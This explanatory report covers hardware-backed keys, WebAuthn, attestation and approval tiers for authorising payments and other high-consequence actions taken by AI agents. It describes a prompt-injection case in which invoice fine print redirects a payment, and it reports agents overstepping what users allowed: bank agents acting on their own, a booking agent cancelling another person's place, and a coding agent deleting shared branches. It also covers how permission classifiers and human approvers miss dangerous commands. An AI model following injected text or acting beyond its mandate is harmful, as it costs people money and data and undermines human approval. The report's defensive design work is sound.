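# Hardware-backed credentials and key custody for authorising high-consequence actions by AI systems

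## Authorisation, keys and signatures: the basics

Hardware-backed authorisation allows an important action in a computer system to go ahead only after someone has signed for it with a cryptographic key. The key is stored in a physical device that doesn't release it. Banks and software companies have long used such keys to protect logins, payments and software releases. AI agents (software that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions through tools and services) create a new use for the method, because they can now start payments and code releases that people used to start.

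A company might use an agent to handle invoices. The agent asks the company's bank to pay a supplier £5,000, and the bank pays. Six months later, an auditor asks who authorised the payment. The bank's log shows a request from the finance manager's account at 15:12 on a Tuesday, but she doesn't remember it. The log entry is equally consistent with a payment she approved and forgot, one the agent made on its own through her login, or one made by a thief with her password.

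### Four questions inside the auditor's question

The auditor's question contains several others, and for a given system the auditor may be able to answer some of them well but not the rest. The definitions in the digital identity guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are a good place to start.

NIST's *Glossary* defines identity as a set of attributes that uniquely describes a subject within a given context. For the finance manager, these are her name, her staff record and her account at the bank. Authentication establishes that the person acting now is her, which she shows by proving that she controls an authenticator tied to her account. NIST also counts a password as an authenticator, but here it is more useful to reserve the term for the device or software that holds a person's private key and signs with it.

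Authorisation concerns what someone may do, but the word has two meanings. NIST defines it as a decision, typically automated, to grant access. In this sense, the bank's software authorised the £5,000 payment if the bank's rules let the finance manager's account pay up to £10,000. The auditor, however, wants to know which person agreed to the payment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across several organisations, is closer to the auditor's sense. It requires a principal, the party an agent acts for, to sanction the agent to act, with permissions of the correct scope. It helps to use a separate word, approval, for the person's part. An approval is the signed consent of one person, the approver, to one specific action.

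Attribution means establishing who did what, usually after the fact. The same framework defines it as assigning causal responsibility for an outcome to the agents and principals behind it. With AI agents, this requires naming more than one party. *SARC* (2026), a proposal for building governance rules into agent systems, says a record must show who requested the action, which agent planned it and which one executed it, with which tool, under whose authority and against which constraints. It also states that an agent acting for a user "is not the user", and that the record must distinguish the two.

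Existing identity standards give little help with that separation. NIST's guidelines define a subject as a natural person, which excludes AI agents. NIST has begun work on this gap. In a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask for public comment on how to bind an agent's identity to a human's when a human has to approve, and how to trace an agent's actions back to human authorisation in a way that nobody can later deny. They don't answer these questions themselves. By June 2026 NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, had published a summary of the comments on its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* and was still inviting more.

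### Keys, hashes and signatures

Suppose the bank wants better evidence than a log entry. It can ask for a digital signature on each payment. This requires a key pair, which is two related numbers that the finance manager's device generates together. The private key stays in the device, while the public key goes to the bank and can be shared with anyone, because nobody can feasibly work out the private key from it.

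The signer signs an instruction, such as "pay £5,000 to account 12345678 for invoice 2083, payment number 90417". Signing normally starts with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, always gives 256 bits. NIST requires an approved hash function to be one-way, so that nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, and collision-resistant, so that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output. Collision resistance matters a great deal for payments, because without it a fraudster could prepare a £5,000 instruction and a £50,000 instruction with the same hash, get a signature on the small one and attach it to the large one.

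Write *m* for the instruction and *H* for the hash function. The device computes

*s* = Sign(private key, *H*(*m*))

and sends the signature *s* to the bank along with the instruction. The bank takes the instruction it is about to carry out, *m′*, hashes it afresh and runs

Verify(public key, *H*(*m′*), *s*).

The check succeeds if *m′* is the same as *m*. If anyone has changed one digit of the amount or the account number in transit, the hash differs and the check fails.

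Instead of using a key pair, the bank and the finance manager could share one secret key and use it to compute a checksum on each instruction, called a message authentication code. This would also expose tampering. But NIST notes that such codes don't provide non-repudiation, its term for the ability to stop someone falsely denying a transaction. The bank holds the same secret, so it could have made the code itself. With a key pair, the bank can check signatures but can't produce them, so a valid signature gives the auditor evidence that the instruction came from the finance manager.

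Even a mathematically sound signature doesn't hide the instruction or prevent replay, in which someone presents the same signed instruction again. The signature on the £5,000 payment would be just as valid the second time, so the instruction includes a payment number, and the bank keeps a list and refuses any number it has already seen. The bank also needs evidence that the public key belongs to the finance manager. This may be a certificate, in which a trusted authority signs the link between a name and a public key, or the bank's own record from the day she registered her device. If that link is wrong, every later signature will still verify, but under the wrong name.

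### Secrets that anyone can copy, and keys that stay put

Most online services ask users for a secret rather than a signature, and the oldest such secret is the password. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* explains that a password is weak because the user sends the same thing every time, so anyone who captures it once, for example with a fake login page, can use it again.

Software mostly uses access tokens, under a standard called OAuth. An authorisation server checks consent and policy, then issues a string of characters to a program. The program sends the string with each request, so it doesn't need to hold the user's password. The usual kind is a bearer token. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, define it as a token that anyone who has it can use in the same way as any other holder, without proving that they have a key, much as anyone holding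 a banknote can spend it. Tokens can also end up in unintended places, such as server logs. Jones and Hardt advise against putting a token in a web address, partly because servers are likely to log the whole address.

The alternative is to make the holder prove possession of a key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, a 2023 internet standard by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, sets out one method. The authorisation server ties each token to a public key when issuing it. The program must then attach a freshly signed proof to every request. The receiving server checks that the proof and the token go with the same key, so a thief who has only the token cannot use it.

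This is only as good as the protection of the private key, and here hardware comes in. NIST treats a key as exportable unless the authenticator generates, stores and uses it in a protected hardware environment where other software can't reach it. That may be a separate security key on a keyring or a dedicated chip inside a laptop or phone. The computer sends data in and gets a signature back. It never gets the key, and it must not be able to reprogram the chip into releasing it. NIST requires such keys at the highest of its three levels of authentication. (The requirement is about software copying the key. A laboratory that takes the chip apart is a separate threat.)

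But an attacker may be able to use a key even if nobody can copy it. If the hardware signs whatever the computer sends it, whoever controls the computer can get signatures without ever seeing the key. Fett and colleagues warn that malicious code running inside the program can request proofs just as the program does, and that there is most likely no feasible defence at that layer other than keeping such code out. The code can even collect proofs with future timestamps and send them elsewhere for later use, unless the server requires each proof to include an unpredictable value that the server supplies.

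One partial answer is to require a human act for every signature, such as pressing a button on the device. This requirement, which NIST calls authentication intent, makes it harder for malware to use an authenticator without the owner's knowledge. But it proves only that someone pressed a button, not that they approved a particular amount or payee. The DPoP proof has a similar gap. By default it covers only the type of web request and the address it goes to, so for the £5,000 payment the signed part would show a submission to the bank's payments page but not the amount.

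### What changes when an agent makes the request

All of these weaknesses are older than AI agents. Agents make them worse in a few specific ways.

An agent often works inside a person's session, the period after she logs in when the service treats every request as hers. According to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios, leading US banks have found unapproved agents at work inside customer accounts, sometimes acting independently of the customer's instructions. Typically the customer had handed over the login. A senior bank official told Axios that banks have trouble telling an agent the customer authorised from one that has gone rogue, and many banks now give certain AI tools read-only access to account data. TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* points out that the reports establish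 no financial losses, so the scale of harm is unclear. The banks' difficulty is to be expected, because if the agent and the customer present the same credential, the bank can only guess from behaviour which of them is acting. *Artificial Id* (2026), a paper on agents that keep running between instructions, concludes that possession of a user's credential is not enough to show that the user authorised a particular action. By contrast, Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* explains that where a consumer has given an agent the credentials to pay, US law on electronic transfers presumes that the payment was authorised, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended.

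Agents also read text written by strangers. Booth and colleagues describe a typical design in which the agent takes instructions, fetches further material based on them, processes everything and may then act. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the agent then follows as an instruction. In the running example, the supplier's invoice might say in tiny print that the bank details have changed and payment should go to a new account. An accounts clerk would probably ring the supplier, but the agent may simply fill in the new account number. Its request then reaches the bank through a real session with a real token.

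Prompt injection closely resembles cross-site request forgery, a web attack. In NIST's description, someone logged in to a vulnerable bank website clicks a malicious link in an email and unintentionally authorises a large transfer. In both attacks, a genuine credential authorises a request that someone other than its holder wanted. Cross-site request forgery requires a flaw in the bank's website, but prompt injection can work without one.

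AI agents can also find missing authorisation checks faster than people do. *The API was built for applications*, a commentary in the security trade publication SC Media, describes how a man in Melbourne asked his agent to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent discovered that the booking system made no authorisation check on cancelling other members' places. It cancelled the booking of the person ahead of him, which moved him from fourth to third, and it couldn't undo the cancellation. The system may well have correctly identified the member whose agent was making the request, but it didn't check what that member was allowed to do. A person using the system manually might not have noticed this for years.

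Rapid requests also wear down approvers. NIST describes "authentication fatigue" attacks, in which an attacker sends so many login requests to someone's phone that the person may approve one to make them stop. For that reason, NIST no longer accepts a method where the user only compares two codes and taps to approve. An honest agent can cause the same fatigue without an attacker. If it asks the finance manager for forty approvals in an afternoon, the manager may approve the thirty-eighth out of fatigue.

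### Five links

For the auditor to get a sound answer about the £5,000, five things have to be true together.

| Link | What it means for the £5,000 payment | One way it breaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The right person | The finance manager gave the consent, and she had the power to give it | The help desk registered an impostor's device under her name |
| The right key | The signature came from the key in her device, at her request | Malware on her laptop asked the device to sign |
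| The right statement signed | The signed data had the payee, account and amount in it, and she could read them | Her screen displayed £5,000 while the device signed £50,000 |
| The same action carried out | The bank paid what she signed, once | The agent changed the account number after she approved, and the bank didn't compare |
| A record that survives dispute | The company can produce the signed statement, proof of whose key it was that day, and what the bank then did | The log has only the words "payment approved", and any administrator can edit it |

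A strong link does not make up for a weak one elsewhere. Hardware mainly improves the second row of the table, which also covers passkeys (key pairs that replace passwords) and attestation (signed evidence of where a key is held). A company whose staff log in with the best security keys at nine each morning still cannot tell an auditor anything about a payment at 15:12 if the login is all they signed that day.

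The same links apply in more complicated arrangements. If the company requires two directors to approve each large payment (a quorum), the first two rows must hold for each director. The company may also let the agent pay small bills alone under a mandate, a signed statement of what the agent may do and up to what amount. In that case, the statement signed is the mandate, and the bank or the company must check that each payment falls within it.

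Each piece of software between the person and the bank makes the record harder to keep. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that hands a task to a second agent, which picks a third-party add-on, which calls an outside service. The log includes the second agent's call, but not the first agent, which started the task, or how the add-on was chosen. According to the paper, standards for deciding who may act are making progress, while tracing who caused an outcome through such a chain "remains largely open". A signature from the finance manager gives the auditor one fixed point in that chain, provided that someone kept it with the payment it was for.

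## Choosing which actions need a person's approval

The finance manager can't sign for everything an agent does. An agent works through tool calls, each of which is one request to a program or service, such as opening a file, looking up a supplier or submitting a payment. Suppose a company's agents make 2,000 tool calls a day (an invented figure, like the others for this company). At 30 seconds each, checking them all would take 16.7 hours, more than two people can do in a working day. If only 1% of the calls go to a person, that leaves 20 requests and 10 minutes of work. But the company then has to pick the right 1%, because a harmful call among the other 1,980 would go ahead without anyone checking it.

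### Four tiers

A company can sort its agents' actions into four tiers. In the first, the agent acts automatically within its mandate, and staff can read about the action in the log. In the second, the agent still acts without asking, but the system holds the action for a set time or alerts someone who can stop or reverse it. In the third, one person must approve the action before the agent takes it. In the fourth, more than one person must approve it, usually two.

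The most useful criterion is whether the company can undo the action. It can restore an edited file from version control in seconds, but it may never recover a bank transfer once the recipient has moved the money on. The company should also consider how large the loss would be in the worst plausible case, rather than the usual one, and who would bear it. A company may reasonably risk £40 of its own money to save time, but its customers haven't agreed to let it risk their data.

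A delay before an action takes effect helps only if someone reads the alert before the delay runs out. In practice, an action held for four hours from midnight will go ahead without review. Urgency can be a reason to act without waiting for approval. If an agent detects that a company card has been stolen, freezing the card at once and alerting someone is better than asking first, because a wrongly frozen card is easy to unfreeze.

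Here is how the example company might sort ten actions.

| Action by the agent | Can the company undo it? | Possible loss, and who bears it | Tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search the invoice archive | Nothing to undo | None, while the results stay inside the company | Automatic |
| Edit code on a separate branch | Yes, from version control | Some wasted work for the company | Automatic |
| Renew a £40 subscription named in the mandate | Rarely worth the effort | £40 for the company | Automatic |
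| Move old customer files to a bin that keeps them for 30 days | Yes, for 30 days | Disruption for staff and customers | Delay or alert |
| Email payment reminders to 200 customers | Not after sending | Complaints, and worry for customers who owe nothing | Delay or alert |
| Pay £5,000 to a supplier on file | Only if the recipient or its bank cooperates | £5,000 for the company | One person |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes, but not the payments already sent | Every later payment to that supplier | One person |
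| Deploy a new version to production, the live system | Usually, by restoring the old version | An outage for customers | One person |
| Give an account administrator rights | The rights, but not what the account did with them | Anything the system controls | Several people |
| Delete a production database and its backups | No | The customers' data, and perhaps the business | Several people |

Some of these are debatable. A software company that deploys fifty times a day, tests every version and can restore the old one within a minute could move ordinary deployments down to the delay tier. Changing a supplier's bank details needs a person's approval because someone could use a fake invoice to get the details changed and redirect every later payment. A simple rule based on amounts would let the change through because it moves no money.

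The name of the tool is a poor guide to the tier. An agent might use the same delete command to move old files to a bin and to destroy a production database, which are two tiers apart in the table. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which explains how the AI company screens its coding agent's actions, gives real examples. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and it issued a delete command for branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. It makes sense to move an action up a tier when the agent has guessed the target.

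Claude Code sorts actions largely by whether they can be reversed. The agent may freely read and search files, and it may edit files inside the project folder because the user can review those edits through version control. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a separate language model call that decides whether to allow or block the action. Among other things, the classifier blocks irreversible deletions, sending internal data outside, switching off logs, production deployments and changes to the agent's own permissions. An agent that can widen its own permissions can move every other action into the automatic tier, so a change to a mandate needs at least as many approvers as the most consequential action it would allow.

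The service that carries out the action, or a checkpoint in front of it, has to apply the approval tiers. If the agent labels its own requests, an attacker who injects an instruction to delete something can also instruct the agent to label the deletion as routine.

### Tiers in payment law and the AI Act

EU payment law already sorts payments by risk, using exact limits. It normally requires strong customer authentication, in which the payer proves her identity with at least two of three things: something she knows, such as a PIN; something she has, such as a phone; and something she is, such as a fingerprint. For remote payments, the resulting code must also be tied to the amount and the payee. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lists the exemptions from strong customer authentication.

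The simplest exemptions are for small amounts. According to the European Banking Authority's Q&A *Currency conversion of the EUR thresholds contained in the RTS*, a contactless payment of up to €50 is exempt if earlier contactless payments total no more than €150. For remote payments, the limits are €30 and €100. The running total resets whenever the payer authenticates in full. Instead of tracking the total, a provider may count payments and require authentication again after five. The running total matters more for an agent than for a shopper, because software can easily split one large payment into many small ones.

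Another exemption lets a bank or card company skip strong authentication for larger remote payments if its fraud rate, measured by value, is low enough for the amount.

| Largest exempt payment | Highest fraud rate allowed, cards | Highest fraud rate allowed, credit transfers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A card provider that wants to exempt payments of up to €500 may therefore lose no more than one cent to fraud in every €100. Under the regulation's chapter *Exemptions from strong customer authentication*, the provider must also analyse each payment in real time and find none of the listed warning signs. If its fraud rate stays above the limit for two quarters in a row, it loses the exemption for that range of amounts. Most companies choose a limit for their agents once, by intuition, and have no rule for lowering it.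 They could instead tie the limit to each agent's record. An agent might pay up to £250 without approval while its wrong payments stay below a set share of the total, and only up to £100 when they don't.

These numbers will probably change, but not soon, because the EU is replacing the present rules with a Payment Services Regulation. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028*, the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, adopted its position on 29 October 2026. Parliament's economic affairs committee has backed the regulation by 45 votes to two, and the full Parliament is provisionally due to vote on 14 December 2026. The Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) still listed Parliament's adoption as outstanding on 19 November. The regulation applies 21 months after it enters into force, so most of it would start in late 2028 or early 2029.

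An April 2026 compromise text from the Council of the EU leaves the new limits to the European Banking Authority, which has a year after the regulation enters into force to submit a draft. The authority must base exemptions on one or more of the following: the level of fraud risk, the payment's amount or recurrence, the payment channel, and whether the payer is a consumer. A provider may ask for strong authentication even where an exemption applies.

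The same text requires the strictest check when someone delegates authority. A payer who sets up an online mandate for a merchant to collect payments must authenticate strongly if her payment provider takes part in the setup. She must also do so if she raises her spending limit remotely. Payments that the merchant later starts without her involvement need no further authentication. This is close to the automatic tier, because the payer approves the mandate at the start and doesn't approve each payment. But the exemption for merchants doesn't clearly cover an agent that pays bills, because the agent works for the payer, not the merchant.

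Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act contains a rule that belongs in the top tier. It covers remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies a person by comparing, for example, a face on camera with a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. It was due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed it to 2 December 2027.

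When a match is wrong, the person the organisation stops or accuses bears the harm, and had no say in whether to use the system. The organisation itself may lose nothing, so the size of its loss can't explain this rule. The word "separately" matters because, if the second person just confirms what the first one said, the organisation has two names on the record but only one check.

### How many harmful requests get through

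Even after good sorting, an approver will sometimes approve a harmful request. If *N* is the number of requests a year, *p* the share that are harmful and *c* the share of those that approvers catch, the expected number of harmful approvals is

*N* × *p* × (1 − *c*).

The example company sends 20 requests for human approval each working day, or 5,000 over a 250-day working year. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 is harmful and that approvers catch 60% of those. Of the five harmful requests each year, approvers stop three, and two go ahead with a valid signature. If every request needed two approvers who each independently had a 60% chance of catching a harmful one, an average of 5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.8 harmful requests a year would go ahead. If the second approver always made the same decision as the first, two would still go ahead.

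The result depends heavily on *c*, and 60% may be too high. The best recent evidence is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier account. Most prompts are for harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers used Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

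With a catch rate of 13.6%, the example company would approve 4.3 of its five harmful requests a year instead of two. It's unclear how well this figure applies to a finance manager. The testers had no code or money of their own at stake, which probably made them less careful. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and people usually take more care when watched. Anthropic also published the result to argue for replacing the prompts with its own automated screening. The artificial setting is less likely to explain the drop from 17% to 5%, however, because that drop occurred within the experiment.

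Older research on security warnings found the same kind of decline. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2018) tracked people's brain activity and eye movements over five days as they repeatedly saw the same warnings. Their responses weakened with repetition and recovered only partly overnight. In a separate three-week field experiment, people heeded permission warnings for mobile apps less and less, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

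But people don't ignore all warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing, and about a quarter of Chrome's. They clicked through 33% of Firefox's warnings about a website's security certificate, and 70% of Chrome's. One possible reason for that gap is that Firefox could remember a user's exception, so Chrome users saw the same warning more often.

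Attackers have used authentication fatigue to break into companies. In September 2022, an attacker with an Uber contractor's password repeatedly tried to log in. The contractor refused the first approval requests but eventually accepted one. Someone with a 95% chance of refusing each prompt has a 64% chance of accepting at least one in twenty. An agent that keeps resubmitting a refused request also becomes more likely to get approval, even without harmful intent. A refusal should therefore close the request, and a second attempt should go to someone who can see that the first was refused.

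### Fewer prompts, batches and automated screening

Asking less often should help, partly because users who are asked too often turn the prompts off, which approval rates don't show. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either used the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. Those users have in effect moved everything into the automatic tier without a mandate. But fewer prompts won't be enough, because the testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few prompts.

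Batching puts several actions into one request, so that the finance manager approves Friday's forty supplier payments as a list. There is some evidence that people examine larger decisions more carefully. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But someone may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the 39% doesn't measure how often people catch harmful actions. A bad payment is also easy to hide in a long list of good ones. Batching works best for similar, routine items, with anything unusual (a new payee, changed bank details, an amount far above last month's) shown separately. The approver also has to approve a fixed list, because a general plan such as "pay this week's invoices" leaves the agent to choose the payees. Such a plan is in effect a mandate and needs the same kind of limits.

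In Anthropic's experiment, an automated classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, while human testers caught 13.6%. The classifier's performance didn't decline over a session. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers caught only six that it allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Those six were about 5% of the 116 commands the classifier missed, well below the testers' overall rate. The commands that get past the classifier seem to be harder for people to catch too, so a company can't assume that people reviewing them will catch the usual share.

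The classifier does worse on real mistakes than on planted ones. In its earlier account, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude Code had attempted in real sessions by going beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. This weakness matters most here because the auditor's question is about consent. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. At the example company that would be eight calls a day, though the agent can often find another way without asking anyone.

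Other tests of the screening are harder to interpret. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated screening. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models with screening on, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks off, so it's hard to tell from that test how much the screening added.

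Screening works well for calls too numerous for people to review, and it stops some bad requests before they reach an approver. It can't replace the approver in the upper tiers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. And if the classifier alone lets a £5,000 payment through, nobody can give an auditor the name of a person who agreed to it.

A company can measure its own approvers the way Anthropic measured its testers, by planting fake harmful requests that do nothing if approved. Planting one a week gives about 50 a year. If approvers catch 30 of them, the estimated catch rate is 60%, give or take 14 percentage points. The company could then use that rate the way payment law uses a provider's fraud rate, and lower the amount that one person can approve alone whenever too many planted requests get through.

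## How hardware-backed credentials work and how to check one

Once a company has decided which actions need the finance manager's approval, the bank must be able to check that a signature came from a key in her device. Browsers support this through the WebAuthn standard, which covers both passkeys and security keys. The current version, Level 3, is *Web Authentication* (2026) from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. According to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* (2026), Level 1 dates from March 2019, Level 2 from April 2021 and Level 3 from 25 August 2026, although browsers had offered the passkey features in Level 3 since 2024.

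WebAuthn is mainly a way of signing in. A company that uses it to approve a payment has to include the payment details in the signed data, but the messages and most of the checks stay the same.

### Registering a key

Suppose the finance manager logs in to the bank's website, bank.example, and asks to add a new security key. The bank's server generates a challenge, a random value of at least 16 bytes, and sends it to her browser with the bank's identifier, the domain name "bank.example". The browser checks that the page she is on belongs to that domain.

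The browser then writes a short text called the client data. It contains the type of operation (here, creating a credential), the challenge, and the origin, which is the address of the site making the request, such as https://login.bank.example. The browser fills in the origin itself, so the page can't falsify it. The browser hashes the client data with SHA-256 and passes only the hash to the security key, along with the bank's identifier.

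The finance manager touches the key and, if the bank requires it, enters her PIN. The key generates a new key pair for this one service. It keeps the private key and returns the public key, an identifier for the credential and some data about itself, and the bank stores these with her account. Another service would get a different key pair, so two services can't discover that they share a customer by comparing public keys. (If an impostor is logged in as her at this moment, the bank registers the impostor's key.)

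### Signing in

The next morning, the bank's server sends a new challenge, and the browser writes new client data whose type is now sign-in. The security key finds the credential for bank.example, waits for a touch and assembles the authenticator data, which is 37 bytes long in the simplest case.

| Part | Length | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hash of the service's identifier | 32 bytes | SHA-256 of "bank.example" |
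| Flags | 1 byte | Yes-or-no claims, for example that someone touched the device, that it checked a PIN or biometric, and that the key may be copied to other devices |
| Signature counter | 4 bytes | A number that rises with every signature, or zero if the device doesn't count |

The security key then computes

*s* = Sign(private key, authenticator data ‖ SHA-256(client data)),

where ‖ means that one follows directly after the other. The browser sends *s*, the authenticator data and the client data to the bank.

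W3C specifies a 25-step procedure for the server to check all this. The server must confirm that the client data has the right type, the exact challenge it issued and an origin it expects. It must also confirm that the hash of the identifier matches its own domain and that the user-presence flag is set. Finally, it checks the signature with the public key it stored at registration. Because the signature covers the challenge, an attacker can't reuse an old signature to answer a new challenge.

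It is easy to omit the PIN check by mistake, because user verification is only preferred by default and a signature made with a touch alone still passes. A bank that wants evidence of a PIN or fingerprint has to set the option to "required" and then check the user verification flag. Even then, W3C doesn't let the server count the flag as a second factor the first time it is set for a credential, because the server has no reason yet to trust that device's check.

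### Why a fake site can't use the signature

An attacker registers the domain bank-login.example, copies the bank's login page and emails the finance manager a link. The attacker's server relays messages between her and the real bank in real time. This works well against six-digit codes because the bank can't tell from a code which site she typed it into. She types the code into the fake page, and the attacker enters it at the real bank before it expires.

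WebAuthn blocks this attack even if the finance manager doesn't notice the wrong address. The attacker can still obtain a genuine challenge from the bank and pass it to her browser. But if the fake page requests a signature for bank.example, the browser refuses because the page's address is outside that domain. If the page requests one for bank-login.example instead, her security key has no credential for that domain. Even if a faulty key signed anyway, the signed data would contain the hash of "bank-login.example" and the origin https://bank-login.example. The bank would reject both, and the attacker couldn't correct either without invalidating the signature.

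The protection depends on which pages the bank counts as its own. A credential for bank.example normally works on every subdomain, including a forgotten marketing site. WebAuthn Level 3 also lets a service list other domains that can use its passkeys, and PPC Land reports that browsers must support at least five. W3C warns that malicious code on any page within a credential's scope can undo all of WebAuthn's guarantees, so the server should accept only the exact origins it uses for approvals.

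It also depends on the browser identifying the page correctly. The security key receives a hash of the client data and signs it without seeing the contents. Malware that controls the laptop can bypass the browser and send requests straight to the key, labelled as coming from the bank's own page. The key still requires a touch, but the malware can wait until the finance manager is about to log in and expects to touch it. An agent with full control of her computer has the same technical access as that malware.

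### Attestation: what kind of device holds the key

The authenticator itself reports the flags and the counter, and a program can imitate an authenticator. The bank therefore needs attestation to check whether a key pair is stored in hardware.

The maker installs an attestation key in each device at the factory, separate from the device's credential keys. During registration, the device signs the new public key with the attestation key and sends a certificate that links the attestation key, through a chain of signatures, to the maker's root certificate. Many devices of the same model share one attestation key so that services can't use it to track individual owners. The signed data includes the AAGUID, a 128-bit number that identifies the make and model. Any program can copy the AAGUID of a well-known security key, so only the attestation signature ties the number to real hardware.

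The bank then has to find out how secure that model is. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, publishes a signed list of models called the Metadata Service. Each entry gives a model's root certificates, how it protects keys, its certification and its known security problems. The bank looks up the AAGUID, checks that the certificate chain ends at one of the listed roots and reads the model's status. It should repeat the lookup regularly, since researchers may find a flaw in a model years after the bank accepted it.

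Many services never receive the maker's statement, because the default setting for attestation is "none" and the browser then removes the statement before it reaches the server. To get it, the bank has to ask for "direct" attestation. Even then, it may receive self attestation, in which the new key signs for itself, and that gives no evidence about hardware.

Any server should refuse a registration if the challenge, origin or identifier is wrong, or if another account already uses the same credential identifier. For people who approve payments, the bank should be stricter and also refuse:

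- registrations with no attestation or only self attestation
- models that are not on its approved list, or that have an unresolved flaw exposing keys or bypassing the PIN check
- keys whose flags say they can be copied to other devices
- automatic passkey creation, for which W3C drops the requirement that someone touched the device.

W3C permits a server to accept an authenticator it can't verify and treat it as self-attested. That is reasonable for a shopping account. A strict list of accepted models would lock out many of a retail bank's customers, but a company with five approvers can use one because it can buy them all the same model.

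Such a company can go further with enterprise attestation, which may identify the individual device, so the service can accept only the keys the company bought. The browser or device must be configured in advance to allow this for each service. Yubico's *5.8 Firmware Specifics*, which describes the latest software on YubiKey security keys, says that a key can now store 16 approved services, up from two. That leaves room for separate test and production systems.

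Attestation doesn't show who was holding the device. An attacker who intercepts the registration can substitute their own genuine security key, and its attestation will be valid. W3C makes it optional for the server to keep the original attestation and client data. The bank should keep both so that an auditor can repeat the check later.

### Who can copy the key

A passkey may stay on one device, or a provider such as Apple or Google may sync it between the user's devices. The "backup eligible" flag shows whether the key can ever be backed up, and is fixed when the device creates the key. The "backup state" flag shows whether a backup exists now. If both flags are off, the key belongs to a single device. If backup state is on but backup eligible is off, the combination is invalid and the server must reject it. For approvals, the bank should check eligibility, because an eligible key with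 no backup now may be backed up later.

| Where the key is | Who can copy it | Backup eligible | Usual attestation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security key | Nobody through software, though a laboratory may manage it with the device in hand | Off | The maker's certificate and model number |
| Secure chip in a phone or laptop, with a key tied to that device | Nobody through software, but malware on the device may be able to request signatures | Off | Varies by manufacturer |
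| Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in most modern PCs | As for other built-in chips | Off | A certificate authority vouches for the chip |
| Synced passkey | The provider's software, which puts it on the user's other devices, and possibly anyone who takes over the user's account | On | Usually none |
| Program imitating an authenticator | Whoever controls the program | Whatever the program reports | None, or self attestation |

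A secure chip in a phone doesn't guarantee that a key stays on the phone. The built-in password managers on most phones sync passkeys by default, so the same phone can hold both synced and device-bound keys. The last row is the reason to check the flags together with attestation, since a program can falsely report that its key can't be copied.

Synced passkeys protect against fake sites as well as security keys do, because the browser applies the same checks. They are also much more convenient when someone loses a phone. But for the auditor, they weaken the link between the signature and the finance manager's device. If her passkey syncs to a tablet her family uses at home, the signature could have come from the tablet, and the signed data doesn't identify which device was used.

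### NIST's three assurance levels

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set requirements for logins at three authentication assurance levels, AAL1 to AAL3. NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* describes the main differences between them.

| Requirement | AAL1 | AAL2 | AAL3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence that the person controls the authenticator | Basic | High | Very high |
| Factors | One is enough | Two | Two |
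| Resistance to phishing | Not required | The service must offer it | Required |
| Deliberate act by the user | Not required | Recommended | Required |
| Private key that can leave the device | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| New login after | 30 days | 24 hours, or 1 hour without activity | 12 hours, or 15 minutes without activity |

The 12-hour time limit at AAL3 is mandatory, but most of the other limits are recommendations. NIST also explicitly bars synced passkeys from AAL3, because syncing requires a key that can leave the device.

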